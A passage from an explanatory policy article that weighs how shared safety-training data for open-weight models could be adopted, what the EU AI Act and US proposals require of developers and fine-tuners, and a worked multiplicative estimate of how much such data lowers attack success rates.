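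Politics could also hinder adoption. Hedlin argues that the United States should share new methods for making open-weight models safer with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. But an offer from Washington might attract suspicion that a neutral publisher would avoid. Most likely, a Chinese company would take the prompts about weapons and cyberattacks, write its own answers and ignore the rest, which would still be useful. This may already happen without outsiders knowing, because companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai do not publish all their post-training data.

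### What the law requires

European law puts almost no duty on the people who fine-tune open models. The EU's AI Act has had rules for providers of general-purpose models in force since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing that went into the original model. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

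6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²³ operations

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²³, which is a million times the computing needed for a run on 1,000 safety examples. A hospital will almost never reach it, whether its fine-tuning strengthens refusals or removes them. Anyone who does reach it has duties only for the modification.

Original developers have more duties, but the Act exempts models with free and open-source licences from much of the paperwork. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test for serious risks and reduce them, even if they publish the weights. Shared data could help them do this, though the Act does not require any particular dataset. The Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, which may cover some hospital tools, are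 not yet in force.

No federal law in the United States requires safety training before a company publishes a model's weights. Leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against threats such as model theft. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed requiring laboratories that claim this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

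This would give a developer a strong reason to use good safety data, especially if the evaluators fine-tuned the model before testing it. It would also lead companies that already do thorough safety training to release more open models. That could draw users away from weaker models, but it would not improve those models, so the minimum level of safety among open models might not rise.

Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories whose open-weight models meet set criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin also wants government agencies to prefer secure American open-weight models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves. Both ideas could reward models that stay safe after ordinary fine-tuning, if the criteria included tests for this. Neither is in force, and neither would apply to a Chinese developer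 that sells to other countries.

### Which factor limits the benefit

A simple product shows where a project's effort would matter most:

benefit = u × a × g × f

u is the share of harmful requests that go to models whose developers could use the data, and a is the share of those requests that go to models whose developers adopt it. The safety gain g is the fall in the attack success rate, in percentage points, and f is the fraction of that gain that survives later fine-tuning. The result is the fall in the attack success rate across all open-weight models. It applies only to people who use whichever model is at hand.

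This example uses invented values of 30 per cent for u, 10 per cent for a and one half for f. For g, it uses 40 points, the average fall when Wang and colleagues trained five poorly protected models on STAR-1. Those models started at an average of 46 per cent, so even perfect data could not have produced an average fall of more than 46 points.

| Case | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.30 × 0.10 × 40 × 0.5 | 0.6 points |
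| Perfect data | 0.30 × 0.10 × 46 × 0.5 | 0.69 points |
| Nothing lost in fine-tuning | 0.30 × 0.10 × 40 × 1 | 1.2 points |
| Every developer adopts | 0.30 × 1 × 40 × 0.5 | 6 points |

Doubling any factor doubles the benefit, so the limiting factor is the one with the most room to grow. Adoption could rise tenfold and durability could double, but the data could improve by only 15 per cent. Raising adoption from 10 to 20 per cent would add 0.6 points, more than six times as much as perfecting the data.

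A few large decisions could achieve this. If one developer accounted for half of u and adopted the data, the benefit would be 0.15 × 1 × 40 × 0.5, or 3 points. A fine-tuning service could also contribute. Suppose its customers' models receive 5 per cent of harmful requests and 80 per cent of those customers keep the safety examples. Fang and colleagues' regenerated data lowered the share of harmful answers by about 6 points for both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They measured this after fine-tuning, so f is 1 and the benefit is 0.05 × 0.8 × 6, or 0.24 points.

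The product overstates the benefit if the developers who adopt the data are the careful ones. Kumarage and colleagues' safety training lowered the attack success rate of an already safe Qwen model by 1 point on harmful prompts from real conversations. Using that gain in the starting case reduces the estimated benefit from 0.6 points to 0.015. A funder should therefore judge a maintainer by how many poorly protected models have adopted the data and how much safer those models became, and give little weight to downloads.
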